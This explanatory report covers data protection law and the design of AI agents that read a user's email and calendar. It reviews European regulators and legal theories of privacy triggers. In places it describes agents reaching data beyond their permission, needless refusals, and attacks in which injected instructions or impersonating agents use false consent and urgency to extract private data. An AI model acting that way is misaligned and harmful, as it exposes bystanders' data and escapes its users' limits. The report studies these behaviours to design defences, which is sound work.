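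The ICO asked for 30 pieces of evidence, 8 of them on transparency. These included audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. Under security, the ICO asked about tamper-evident logs that identify each agent (Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026)). A developer that keeps nothing would have little to submit. But the AEPD warns that excessive logs create risks of their own. A log could satisfy both regulators by recording operations and leaving out the contents of messages, but neither has said exactly how much logging is enough. The ICO's guidance is due in spring 2027.

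The AEPD's 71-page guidance of February 2026 doesn't bind courts or other countries' regulators, but a company that ignores it in Spain should expect to have to explain why. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the rights of access, correction and erasure can extend to an agent's memories and logs. Also in February 2026, the Dutch regulator warned that highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems can create serious risks, and that the organisations deploying them remain fully accountable.

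The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary forum of four UK regulators: the ICO, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom (DRCF, 2026). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement of 30 October, outlined how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about what they expect of firms launching such products (DRCF, 2026). They complained that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

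This kind of forum cannot make rules. Each member enforces its own laws, and the letter informs ministers but binds no one. Eight days after the letter, Muse launched in the UK, and Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the EU, has gone furthest in writing about runs like Maya's. It administers Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty. Its draft guidelines on language models, dated 26 August 2026, include a section on agents, according to Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*. They state that personal data may have been processed along the way even if none appear in the input or the final output, which is almost exactly the case with the answer "Thursday".

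The draft also provides that calling a system an agent must not dilute the roles of controllers and processors. It says it interprets the treaty without adding obligations. The treaty's committee planned to adopt the text in November, but no report of its adoption had appeared by early December, so it is safer to cite it as a draft.

### Ireland's statement of 4 December

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads GDPR supervision of many of the largest technology companies, which have their EU headquarters there. On 4 December 2026, it published a statement about AI agents after several weeks of talks with some of these companies, which it did not name (Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026)).

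The DPC began by saying that an agent connected to email or direct messages gains access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of the most private data about a person. It added that people who write to the agent's user probably don't know about the agent, or that it could access and process their data. This description applies whether or not the agent stores anything, which fits the Court of Justice's view that consulting data is enough to count as processing it.

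The only practice that the DPC declared unlawful under the GDPR was training models on data extracted from private messages through an agent, which several companies had planned to do. The DPC called this a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and obtained commitments that it will not happen. The DPC also said that companies may not train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and its talks with them on this continue.

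Training on a message requires keeping it, which Maya's run does not do. The DPC expressly limited its statement to training, so the statement does not show that the DPC objects to training but accepts reading. The DPC also said that it would continue assessing other issues raised by agents, together with other European authorities.

An opponent of agents also cannot cite the statement as a ruling that reading bystanders' emails is unlawful, because it raised "significant issues" about the people who write to an agent's user without resolving them. It gave no legal ground for reading their messages, no exception that would cover their health data, and no guidance on how a company should inform them.

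The statement is also not a formal decision. To fine a company or order it to stop, the DPC would have to open an inquiry, hear the company and, in cross-border cases, consult the other authorities concerned. The DPC says it will work to uphold the companies' commitments, with further regulatory action if necessary.

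## Designing an agent that reads less and keeps less

Maya's assistant opened 40 emails because its developer gave it a search tool for the whole mailbox and let the model decide what to look up. The developer can reduce what the assistant reads and keeps at several points, from the search to the end of the session, but each change makes the assistant more expensive, slower or less likely to finish its tasks.

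The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) lists many measures for limiting what an agent reads and keeps. It addresses organisations and leaves out household use, but a firm that offers an assistant to the public can use most of these measures. The AEPD also warns against piling up safeguards without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

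### Why instructions are not enough

The easiest measure is to add a sentence telling the model to read only what it needs. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models limit what they read, giving ten agents 1,182 tasks with invented records in areas such as health care and finance. The agents could finish every task without reading personal data they didn't need, and nobody tried to trick them. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory values from a patient's record. Its search tool accepted either a list of fields or an asterisk for the whole record, which included the patient's identity number and home address.

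An agent failed if it took personal data into its context window beyond the minimum the researchers had fixed beforehand. Failure rates ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that finished more tasks generally took in more personal data, but GPT-5.1 finished nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4 and failed in only 20.6% of cases, so a capable model can limit what it takes in fairly well.

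Adding a privacy instruction lowered GPT-5.1's rate to 11.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.2% to 36.5%. All five models tested this way still had more than half their original rate. The standard was strict because it counted anything useful only for double-checking as surplus. Newer models may behave differently.

Quoting the law to the model may not help either. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 variants of 60 harmless requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. The requests covered six areas of EU law, including data protection. The models acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of runs. Adding the relevant articles to the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best performer, hardly changed its score. The researchers checked only the first step of each run and discarded runs in which the model didn't call the necessary tool,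 so the percentages are rough. Each percentage also combines all six areas, and the rate for data protection alone might be higher or lower.

Software limits are more reliable, because a model cannot read a message that the mail tool does not return. Zhang and colleagues recommend tools that return only certain fields, restricted views of the data, and rules that software checks before each tool call. They point out that clearing the context window later cannot undo the reading.

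### Narrowing what enters the context window

Maya's assistant searched for every message that matched two names. The developer could restrict the tool to messages that the two friends sent in the past two weeks and have it return only the date and subject of each. The agent would then choose which ones to open.

This adds a model run and can miss something useful, such as an email in which Maya's sister mentions that one friend will be away. It is hard to determine which data a task requires when the user describes it in ordinary language, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the semantic boundary problem. The agent could ask Maya before widening the search, but if it asks often, she will start approving requests without reading them.

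The AEPD gives an example of avoiding the search. To check whether an employee is on a guest list, a company could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. Maya's assistant could likewise ask the two friends which evenings suit them instead of opening old emails. The answer might take a day instead of a minute, but the friends would choose what to disclose.

Even the emails that the agent needs contain material it doesn't need. Software can remove signatures, attachments and quoted earlier messages by fixed rules. It can also replace names with codes such as "Friend A" and keep the key away from the model. The AEPD applies this idea to each operation separately. For example, a program that checks an email's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and a program that sends the email doesn't need to analyse the text.

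Private facts are harder to remove than names. A fixed rule can catch a telephone number but probably not "my usual Tuesday session". A model could do better, but *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) reports poor results from asking GPT-4o to strip unnecessary details from a user's data before an agent started work. Lahjouji and Colaco note that a filter strong enough to protect people can also make the agent fail at its task. If the filter deletes the friend's sentence about hospital treatment, the agent may propose a Tuesday. Replacing the sentence with "unavailable on Tuesdays" would solve that problem.

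Calendar access is easier to limit. Many calendar services can return only the times when a person is busy, without appointment titles. If the agent has to use a web page, software can crop each screenshot to the evening hours before the model sees it. The software can also read the page's accessibility tree, a text outline made for screen readers, and send the model only selected elements.

The *AgentDAM* experiments suggest that agents lose little without screenshots. GPT-4o finished 43.5% of tasks with the text outline alone and 45.5% when it also received annotated screenshots. But it leaked data about equally often either way, so the outline protects people only if software first removes the data the task doesn't need.

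### Separating the reading from the acting

A small model on Maya's phone could read the emails and pass only the possible dates to a larger model elsewhere, so the larger model's provider would never receive the emails. The AEPD suggests using small models in this way to sort and clean data between an agent's steps.

On-device models drain the battery, don't run well on every phone and make more mistakes. In the *PrivacyPeek* test, Llama 3.2 3B finished 54.5% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 finished 86.5%. Finding dates in a few emails is much simpler than most of those tasks, so the gap might be smaller here.

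A developer can also separate the two jobs on a server. *GapLeak* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a design in which one model filters the user's data and a second model works only with what the task requires. In Maya's case, the reading model would have no tools and would have to answer in a fixed format: a code for the friend, a date, and "free" or "busy". That format has no field for a diagnosis. The planning model would see the list of dates and book the table.

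The split also limits the damage that a malicious email can do. The AEPD cites a security guideline called the Rule of 2, under which an agent should not combine handling material from untrusted sources, having access to sensitive information, and acting automatically without further safeguards. Maya's original assistant would combine all three if it could also make bookings. After the split, an email with hidden instructions could still make the reading model report false dates, but that model could not forward her mail to anyone.

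The protection disappears if the planning model keeps its own access to the mailbox. *GapLeak* distinguishes the data an agent has permission to use from the data it can reach. When web agents lacked information for a task, they turned to sources outside their permission, and manipulated instructions on websites then induced them to disclose what they had gathered. Telling the agents to use as little access as possible only partly reduced the disclosures and lowered the share of tasks they finished. The developer should therefore remove the planning model's mailbox login. If the reading model misses something, the planning model then has to ask Maya.

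### Limiting what goes to outsiders

An agent can read the right emails and still tell a restaurant too much. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a payment date to an auditor. The agent sends the whole transaction record, including the card number. They define the surplus as

surplus = (sent − (needed ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved

Here "sent" is the retrieved data that reached the outsider, "needed" is the data the task requires, "intended" is what the user asked to share, and "retrieved" is everything the agent got from the source. The sign ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ keeps only what they have in common.

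The researchers mapped which tools could pass data to which others, then wrote requests that would lead an agent from a private source to an outside recipient. They ran these requests on five existing agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, all using the same underlying model. The agents sent unnecessary data on 759 of 2,337 routes (32.5%) in at least one of five attempts, and in 26.3% of individual runs. In those runs, 79.6% of the fields sent were unnecessary.

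Every request involved sending something private to an outsider, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often agents do this in everyday use. Three language models voted on which fields were necessary. People checked 319 routes that the method had flagged in four other test agents and confirmed 295.

The differences between the five agents are more useful to a builder. Claude Code sent surplus data in 11.7% of runs and Codex in 33.6%, although both used the same model and tools, so the software around the model must account for much of the difference. Maya's original run would have scored perfectly on this test because the agent sent nothing to an outsider. Her 37 irrelevant emails would show up only in a test of what the agent reads.

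Instructions work better at limiting what an agent sends. *AgentDAM* gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site. Each agent also received a private chat or email thread that mixed useful facts with irrelevant private ones, and a second model checked whether the agent typed any of the irrelevant ones. *AgentDAM* then added a privacy instruction with worked examples of the reasoning.

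| Model | Tasks finished, before → after | Tasks without a leak, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% → 41.5% | 63.8% → 91.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.1% → 32.1% | 54.1% → 82.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0% → 42.3% | 74.8% → 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% → 38.6% | 88.2% → 93.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% → 30.9% | 90.2% → 93.5% |

Most of the lost tasks were needless refusals, such as an agent declining to comment on a post. GPT-4o finished 4 percentage points fewer of its tasks and gained almost 28 points in privacy, which most developers would accept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more in finished tasks than it gained in privacy. The instruction helped most with long texts. Among the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, the number in which at least one model leaked something fell from 89 to 18.

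These models are old, and the two tests differ in many ways. But there is a plausible reason why instructions reduced leaks here more than they reduced intake in *PrivacyPeek*. A model with a text in front of it can judge which parts to repeat, but it often can't judge an email without opening it.

Software can also remove unnecessary sensitive data from an agent's outgoing requests. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested a program that does this by rewriting tool calls. Without the program, agents sent an average of 5.88 sensitive items per call, about 3.7 of them unnecessary, and included medical details even in travel and workplace requests. An ordinary detector of personal data did less well than the program, partly because it missed facts that the text only implied.

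A fixed form with the date, time, number of guests and Maya's name would be enough for her booking. The AEPD recommends this kind of rigid format. Without a free-text box, the agent can't mention the hospital, but Maya would have to add any allergy herself.

A friend's agent might also ask Maya's agent for information. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, studied such exchanges with simulated email and messaging apps. One agent held a secret about a person, and another tried to get it. They scored each exchange from 0% (nothing disclosed) to 100% (everything disclosed in the first action). Later disclosures received lower scores.

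A language model then alternately improved the attacker's and the defender's instructions on five scenarios. Plain requests scored 3.4%. Invented consent and false urgency raised the score to 76.0%, and a rule requiring the person's explicit confirmation cut it to 2.5%. The attacker then pretended to be that person while writing from its own account, which raised the score to 42.2%. The final defence checked the sender's identity at every step and contacted the person directly if necessary, which reduced the score to 7.1%. On 100 other scenarios, the strongest attack against this defence scored 4.9%.

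In a small trial with a real Outlook account and an agent running GPT-5.1, the impersonation worked in three of five attempts. A developer shouldn't rely on the model to verify the sender, since ordinary mail software can compare the sender's address with the one in Maya's contacts. But a friend who writes from a new address would then have to wait for Maya's approval.

### Ending the session and dividing the memory

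Once the agent has answered, the software should delete the context window, downloaded files, screenshots and anything a sub-agent received. The AEPD recommends a separate retention period for each component and the option of switching off lasting memory for particular subtasks. Without this data, Maya can't resume the task the next day, and the developer has less information to investigate any mistake she reports. Developers also have to switch off the storage options and caches that providers turn on by default.

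Some assistants need a memory to be useful. The AEPD contrasts one large store with separate compartments for each purpose, case and user. A customer service agent that puts all past complaints in one store might reveal one customer's details to another. Maya's assistant could keep "prefers Thursdays" in a compartment for her social life that it can't open when she uses the assistant for work, though she would sometimes have to tell it the same thing twice.

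Giving each note an expiry date from the start is also safer, because Lahjouji and Colaco found no existing control that fully meets the obligation to delete or revoke what an agent has already written to memory.

### Logs that leave out the content

Every measure so far removes records, but a firm has to be able to show that its agent behaved lawfully. For traceability, the AEPD recommends logging the information handled during the agent's reasoning, the sources it opened, and the inputs and outputs of the services it used. For minimisation, it recommends that shared components, such as the language model, record only the origin and type of each request. It reconciles these recommendations by allowing the content to be kept in a separate log for each purpose, under the controller's own rules.

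For a dinner date, unlike the rejection of a tenant, the firm could leave the content out altogether and record only which sources the agent opened, when and why. A log of a redesigned run might look like this:

| Time | Purpose | Action | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 19:02:11 | Find a dinner date | Listed dates and subjects | Mail from senders 7f3a and c91e, last 14 days | 11 messages |
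| Mon 19:02:13 | Find a dinner date | Opened messages | Mail from senders 7f3a and c91e | 6 messages |
| Mon 19:02:15 | Find a dinner date | Read busy times | Calendar, evenings only | 7 evenings |
| Mon 19:02:19 | Find a dinner date | Deleted working data | Server memory and temporary files | All |

The codes stand for the two friends' addresses. The software computes each one as

code = H(key, address)

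where H is a function that always turns the same address and key into the same short string, and that nobody can practically reverse without the key. If a friend asks whether the agent has read her emails, the firm computes the code for her address and looks it up. A thief who steals only the log cannot do this. If the firm uses a new key every month and destroys each one after, say, 90 days, it can no longer look up the older entries by address.

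The software should fill in the purpose from a fixed list. If the model wrote its own explanation, it might write "avoid Tuesday because of hospital treatment", which would put health data in the log. The log should also leave out search terms and subject lines, which can reveal just as much. Even then, the log remains personal data while the key exists.

A log without content can show that the agent opened six messages, but not whether it needed them or what it concluded from them. Tests on invented mailboxes can supply some of that evidence, because the developer can keep full records of those runs. The AEPD recommends "golden" tests, which have fixed inputs and known correct results, and repeating them after each change. The firm could then show a regulator full records of the test runs and content-free records of the real ones, with the same version number on both. This is weaker evidence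 than full records of the real runs, because real mailboxes contain things the tests didn't cover.

### Maya's run redesigned

Suppose the narrower search opens 6 emails, all from the two friends, including the one about hospital treatment. The table compares the original run with three redesigns. The original used default settings, and the developer also saved traces and screenshots. The redesigns use a provider with zero data retention but leave its prompt cache on.

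| | Original run | Narrow search, reading model on a server | Narrow search, reading model on Maya's phone | Assistant asks the friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old emails opened | 40 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| People whose emails a model reads | 15 | 2 | 2 | 2, only their replies |
| Calendar screenshots | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emails that reach the model provider | 40 | 6 | 0 | 2 replies |
| A model reads about the treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the friend mentions it again |
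| Places that still hold material from the run | 5: provider's log, saved conversation, prompt cache, trace, screenshots | 1: prompt cache | 1: prompt cache, with coded dates only | 1: prompt cache |

All four versions also leave the answer in Maya's chat history, and the redesigned ones leave the log. The developer can remove 13 of the 15 senders from the run by narrowing the search, which is probably the easiest change.

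The friend with the hospital appointments gains much less from it. In both versions with a narrow search, a model still reads her sentence because she is one of the people Maya wants to meet. Running the model on the phone keeps the sentence off the firm's servers, which greatly eases the problem of finding an exception for health data. Only the last version avoids reading the sentence, but Maya has to wait for two replies.

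### How each design fails

Most of these failures would go unnoticed in normal use, since Maya sees only a date. Developers can find them by planting a made-up phrase, such as the name of an invented illness, in a fake mailbox and searching the places where it shouldn't appear.

| Design | How it can fail | How the developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow search | It misses an email from someone else that rules out the date | Test mailboxes with the decisive email outside the search limits; friends who keep declining |
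| Masked fields | A clue survives, or the filter deletes a date that the agent needs | The planted phrase appears in the model's input; wrong dates in tests |
| Cropped screenshots | The website changes its layout and the crop shows the wrong hours | Software checks each crop for the expected hour labels |
| Model on the phone | It misreads a date, or the app silently sends the emails to a server instead | Tests with the network switched off; checks of outgoing traffic |
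| Separate reading model | It slips extra text into its answer or follows instructions in an email | Software rejects and counts every answer that isn't in the fixed format |
| Limits on outside tools | The agent puts a private reason into a free-text box | The planted phrase reaches a dummy restaurant site |
| Clean ending | A crash leaves temporary files, or an update turns logging back on | A search of all storage for the planted phrase after each test |
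| Separate memory | A note from one compartment appears in another | A planted note in the social compartment turns up in a work task |

A planted phrase detects only copies that keep its wording. If the agent describes the illness in other words or lets it influence a choice, the developer needs the repeated comparisons to detect this.

The software can also stop a run that becomes unusually large. The AEPD recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt an agent when, for example, it accesses data on a mass scale. A limit of ten emails would have stopped Maya's original run at the eleventh. The same limit would interrupt a search for a lost invoice, so the developer should set a different limit for each purpose. The developer should also log every interruption, because a rise after a model update probably means the new model is reading more than the old one did.

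## Choosing what should trigger privacy duties in law

How many developers build agents that read and keep less will depend partly on the law. A legislature writing a privacy statute from scratch has to choose the event that triggers a company's duties, which could be storing personal data, reading it or inferring something from it. It also has to decide how much the company must then do. Many arguments about the trigger are really about how heavy the duties should be.

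### Storage

The argument for making retention the trigger is that most familiar privacy disasters require a stored copy. Thieves can't steal data a company has deleted, the company can't find new uses for it, and police and courts can't obtain it. American police used to get warrants thousands of times a year for Google's database of where hundreds of millions of phone users had been, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain such records from a company, even records covering only a few hours. By then Google had moved the location histories onto users' own devices, so police could no longer get them from Google with a warrant. Chatbot conversations are a newer store of personal data, and the Congressional Research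 Service has examined how the constitutional limits on searches apply when police ask for them.

A developer who kept nothing would have no duties under this trigger, which gives developers a strong incentive to delete data. But the rule is fair to Maya's friends only if reading that leaves no copy does them no harm. The American judge Richard Posner (2005) made the classic argument for that view in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, where he defended electronic surveillance by US intelligence agencies. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. Computers sift the data first, so officers never read most of it. On this reasoning, Maya's assistant did no harm by opening 37 emails it didn't need, because no person saw them.

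The law professor Orin Kerr reached a similar position on the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits government searches. In 2005 he proposed that a search of a computer occurs when information is "exposed to possible human observation", for example on a screen, and not when the machine copies or processes it. *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2026) applies the idea to scans of huge databases and to AI queries. Kerr would measure a search by what its results reveal, expressly or by implication, not by how much raw data the computer scans.

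Kerr's test is stricter than it looks, because an agent's output can reveal something about people it doesn't name. If an employer's agent scans staff mail and names two people who may be ill, its report also implies that it found no such signs in everyone else's mail. The answer "Thursday", by contrast, reveals almost nothing about the 13 people who happened to be in Maya's search results.

Neither man's argument supports a retention trigger as it stands. Posner's sentence covers collection as well as processing, so it would let an agency store everyone's emails indefinitely as long as nobody opened them. In *Searches and Seizures in a Networked World*, a reply to Kerr, Zittrain (2006) objected that if copying doesn't count as a search, the government can gather people's files in advance, and only its own self-restraint then limits what it looks for. He added that people who know they are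 being recorded behave differently, even if nobody abuses the records. Kerr also found unlimited copying troubling and considered treating copying as a seizure. A defender of the retention trigger therefore has to agree with Posner about momentary reading and with Zittrain about stored copies.

That combination is coherent, but it depends on how computers worked when Posner was writing. A program sifted the data and a person decided what to do with the result, so a message that the program discarded had no further effect on anyone. An agent both sifts the data and acts on the result. Stanley (2012) argues in *Computers vs. Humans*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that what matters is how far an intrusion has real-world consequences for the person, whoever or whatever does the looking. The security expert Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, also rejects the idea that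 monitoring affects privacy only when a person sees the results. If the assistant avoids Tuesdays because of the friend's treatment, the reading has affected her, though trivially. If an agent turns down a prospective tenant after reading about the same treatment, the effect is serious. Nobody has stored or seen the text in either case.

In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, Müller (2009) tried to refute Posner with a dilemma. If the machine analysing the data understands what it reads, it has breached privacy just as a human reader would. If it does not, a person must finish the analysis and will see the data. Agents weaken this argument because they can finish the job without a human, whether or not they can be said to understand. Stanley's test works better for agents because it asks what happened to the person, which can be answered without first settling what goes on in the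 machine.

Agents can also disclose things without storing them. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that, across 3,464 test interactions, language models shared more personal data when the researchers presented the recipient as an AI agent instead of a human. The odds ratio was 3.70, which would imply, for example, that if a model leaked something to humans in 20% of cases, it would leak to agents in about 48%. The effect was largest in health care and finance. It was not universal, partly because models in the corporate and legal tests already leaked too much to leave much room for an increase.

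Applying privacy duties only when an agent keeps data would also create bad incentives. An assistant with lasting access to a mailbox can search it again tomorrow, so its developer could avoid the duties by deleting today's results and lose little. The people whose information is in the mailbox would be as exposed as if the assistant had kept a copy. The landlord would likewise have a reason to destroy the only evidence of why the agent rejected the tenant.

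A defender could reply that other laws deal with these harms. Discrimination law and duties of confidence don't depend on whether the landlord kept the emails. But they mostly apply after the event, and the tenant needs evidence to use them.

### Reading

An access trigger is easier to apply. A company knows whether its software reads emails, and a regulator can check this from the design without searching every cache. The trigger is also hard to evade. If a law leaves a gap for brief handling, companies will argue that they fall within it, as Bunnings did with its four milliseconds. If a statute exempted runs shorter than ten seconds, developers would design runs to finish in nine. The US government made a related argument in *Chatrie*, that a few hours of location data was too little to count, and the majority refused to set a minimum.

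In *The law of everything* (2018), the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued that the EU defines personal data so broadly that, as sensors and software spread, nearly all information will count. The GDPR's demanding rules would then apply to everything and become impossible to maintain. Her argument concerned the definition of personal data, but an access trigger makes the problem worse by covering "any operation" on "any information". Besides spam filters and spell-checkers, it covers screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people. If the law required the sender's consent before software could read an email, a blind person would need permission to read her own email, while a sighted person would not.

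A statute can exempt people without changing its trigger. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for private purposes, and the maker of a screen reader that runs entirely on the user's computer handles no data. At work, the employer is responsible for the emails its staff read with such software, as it is for those they read by eye. The exemptions don't cover a company whose tool sends pictures to its own servers to describe them to a blind user. That company receives other people's data, and it seems reasonable to expect it to keep that data secure.

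Purtova suggested that the law should eventually stop distinguishing personal from other data, let all processing trigger protection, and find ways to scale that protection. Her warning is therefore an argument against giving everyone the same heavy duties, rather than for a narrower trigger.

National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) takes the worry further for agents. It argues that nobody can predict what an agent will read, and that strict limits on the amount of data are no longer feasible if society wants what agents can do. The first point has some merit, since Maya's assistant chose its own search terms. The second is too pessimistic, because a developer can cut Maya's run from 40 emails to 6 by restricting one tool. According to the article, defenders of existing law reply that a company can declare a broad purpose at the outset. That would formally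 satisfy the rule, but a purpose as broad as "assisting the user" hardly limits anything.

A less obvious difficulty arises in countries where people lose protection against the police by handing information to others, as under the US third-party doctrine. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, Tokson noticed that courts had begun to treat automated systems like human recipients, so that sending an email through a provider's computers might forfeit the sender's rights. He agreed with Posner's premise and concluded that exposure to machines alone involves "no cognizable loss of privacy". But he used it to argue for protecting people. If no one has learned anything, the sender has given up no privacy, and the police should need a warrant.

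A law that treats machine reading as equal to human reading could therefore weaken citizens' rights against the police. *Chatrie* makes this less likely in the United States, because the Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to location records that users had shared with Google. Drafters can remove the remaining risk by stating that the statute creates duties for whoever reads the data and takes no rights away from the people the data is about.

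### Inference

Making inference the trigger for privacy duties comes closest to addressing the harm people fear from a capable reader. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that data protection law gives people too little control over the conclusions companies draw about them. They proposed a right covering "high-risk" inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that are hard to verify and used for important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. The person could challenge the result afterwards.

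Alicia Solow-Niederman, in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), explained why control over one's own data doesn't solve the problem. A company can learn a pattern from many people's data and apply it to someone whose data it never included. It can then draw sensitive conclusions from harmless details, and nobody can predict which details to guard. Even if Maya's friend never mentioned her health in an email, a model could guess at it from a gap every Tuesday in a shared calendar. National Law Review gives a similar example of an agent that starts by counting steps on a fitness tracker and ends up estimating burnout or heart trouble.

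If inferences trigger privacy duties, a company has to know which ones count. A spell-checker infers which word the writer meant, and a spam filter infers that a sender is dishonest, so any statute must distinguish these from a guess that someone has cancer. Even with a good distinction, an inference that the agent never writes down is hard to detect, and a developer who owed duties only after discovering one would have a reason not to look.

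The best reply is to attach the duties to what a company tries to infer, or to what reasonable testing would show that its system infers. The EU's AI Act already contains one rule of this sort, which since February 2025 has banned most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. A legislature can evidently define a particular inference well enough to ban it. But such definitions can be narrow. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so an employer whose agent looks for low mood in the wording of emails would fall outside it.

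Inference also comes too late to be the only trigger. A company could copy a million private emails into a training set without inferring anything about their authors.

### Whether information stays in its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum takes a different approach, contextual integrity, in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under this theory, people expect information to move according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it, and a flow that breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information is not secret. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) applies the theory to AI agents and divides a flow into five parts: the type of data, the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or condition of the transfer.

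Maya's friend told her about the treatment in confidence. If the assistant uses that to avoid picking a bad evening, most people would think this is what the friend wanted when she mentioned her Tuesdays. If the assistant passes the same sentence to a restaurant, the recipient has changed and the friend has good reason to object. The change of recipient separates these two cases more clearly than storage or reading does.

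Norms are hard to write into a statute, though, because a simple list can forbid too much. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* gives a model norms that mark "email content" as inappropriate to share with anyone in a group ranging from partners and close friends to neighbours. Taken literally, that would stop Maya's assistant from telling her partner when dinner starts if the time came from an email.

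Researchers can at least measure privacy norms. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 people each rated 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, judging how appropriate each one was and how much it would concern them. The scenarios varied in details such as the recipient's role and location, the purpose, and whether the user had consented. A regulator could use the same method to study agents that read email, surveying senders as well as users. Developers would still have to guess how people would judge an unusual email, because the results would be averages.

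Contextual integrity works better for deciding whether a use of data is acceptable than for deciding whether a statute applies, since a company needs to know that it is covered before weighing norms. Developers can also apply contextual integrity directly. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen, includes an instruction that requires the agent to work out who will read its output before writing it. The instruction includes a reminder that every invitee can see a calendar entry's description, including people outside the organisation. If an assistant wrote "moved from Tuesday because of chemo" in a dinner invitation, it would disclose the chemo to every guest.

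### What the public accepts

Surveys show plenty of unease but give little evidence of which trigger people would choose. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people, 71% of American adults thought that more use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make it more secure. Among those who didn't use chatbots, 54% gave concern about how their personal information would be used as a major reason. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 5% had that much confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively.

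These answers are about AI in general. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, fewer than one person in 200 mentioned agents. Somebody who fears voice-cloning fraud and somebody who dislikes the idea of a model reading her letters would both have answered "less secure". The Australian survey that Laguilles reported did ask about agents, but it asked about people's control over their own agents, and a friend who writes to Maya has no control over Maya's.

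The most relevant evidence on the dispute between Posner and his critics is old. Tokson examined internet users' behaviour and expectations, and found that they distinguished sharply between disclosure to people and disclosure to automated systems. That supports a lenient rule for machine reading. But the systems those users had in mind delivered mail or chose advertisements, and couldn't summarise or answer a letter.

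A legislature that wanted better evidence could commission a survey that changes one fact at a time: whether the agent keeps the email, whether a person sees it, whether the agent works out something new, and whether it acts on what it read. If people minded the agent working out new things and acting on what it read much more than they minded it keeping the email, the legislature would have a good reason not to make duties depend on storage alone. The survey should put the same questions to mailbox owners and to people who write to them, because the agent benefits the owner but usually not the sender.

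### A low threshold with duties that grow

A legislature can choose more than one trigger for privacy duties. It can bring a company under the statute when its software reads personal data, impose only light duties at that point, and add more when something riskier happens.

| What happens | Duties it adds |
|---|---|
| Software reads personal data | State a purpose, publish a notice, keep the data secure, read no more than the task needs |
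| The company stores a copy | Set a time limit, answer requests for copies and deletion |
| The company sets out to infer something sensitive, or tests show that its system does | Justify the inference beforehand, check its accuracy, let people challenge it |
| An agent sends data to an outsider or makes a decision that matters to someone | Keep a record of the sources, explain the decision, offer human review |
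| The company reuses the data, for example for training | Obtain fresh permission or rely on a specific law |

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasons in much the same way about the police. In the number-plate case, it said that no personal data is insignificant in modern data processing, which sets a very low threshold for protection. It also treats collecting data and comparing them with a list as two separate interferences, and requires a justification that matches their weight. Police could therefore use the same scanners at checkpoints set up to prevent serious offences, but not to protect interests of minor importance.

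Engineers can build controls that follow the same steps. Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's permissions into four kinds, covering the data it can access, the inferences it can draw, the tools it can use and the actions it can take. They argue that ordinary access control deals only with data access, and that software must check the other three when the agent acts. The limit on inferences is the hardest to enforce, for the same reasons that an inference trigger is hard to apply.

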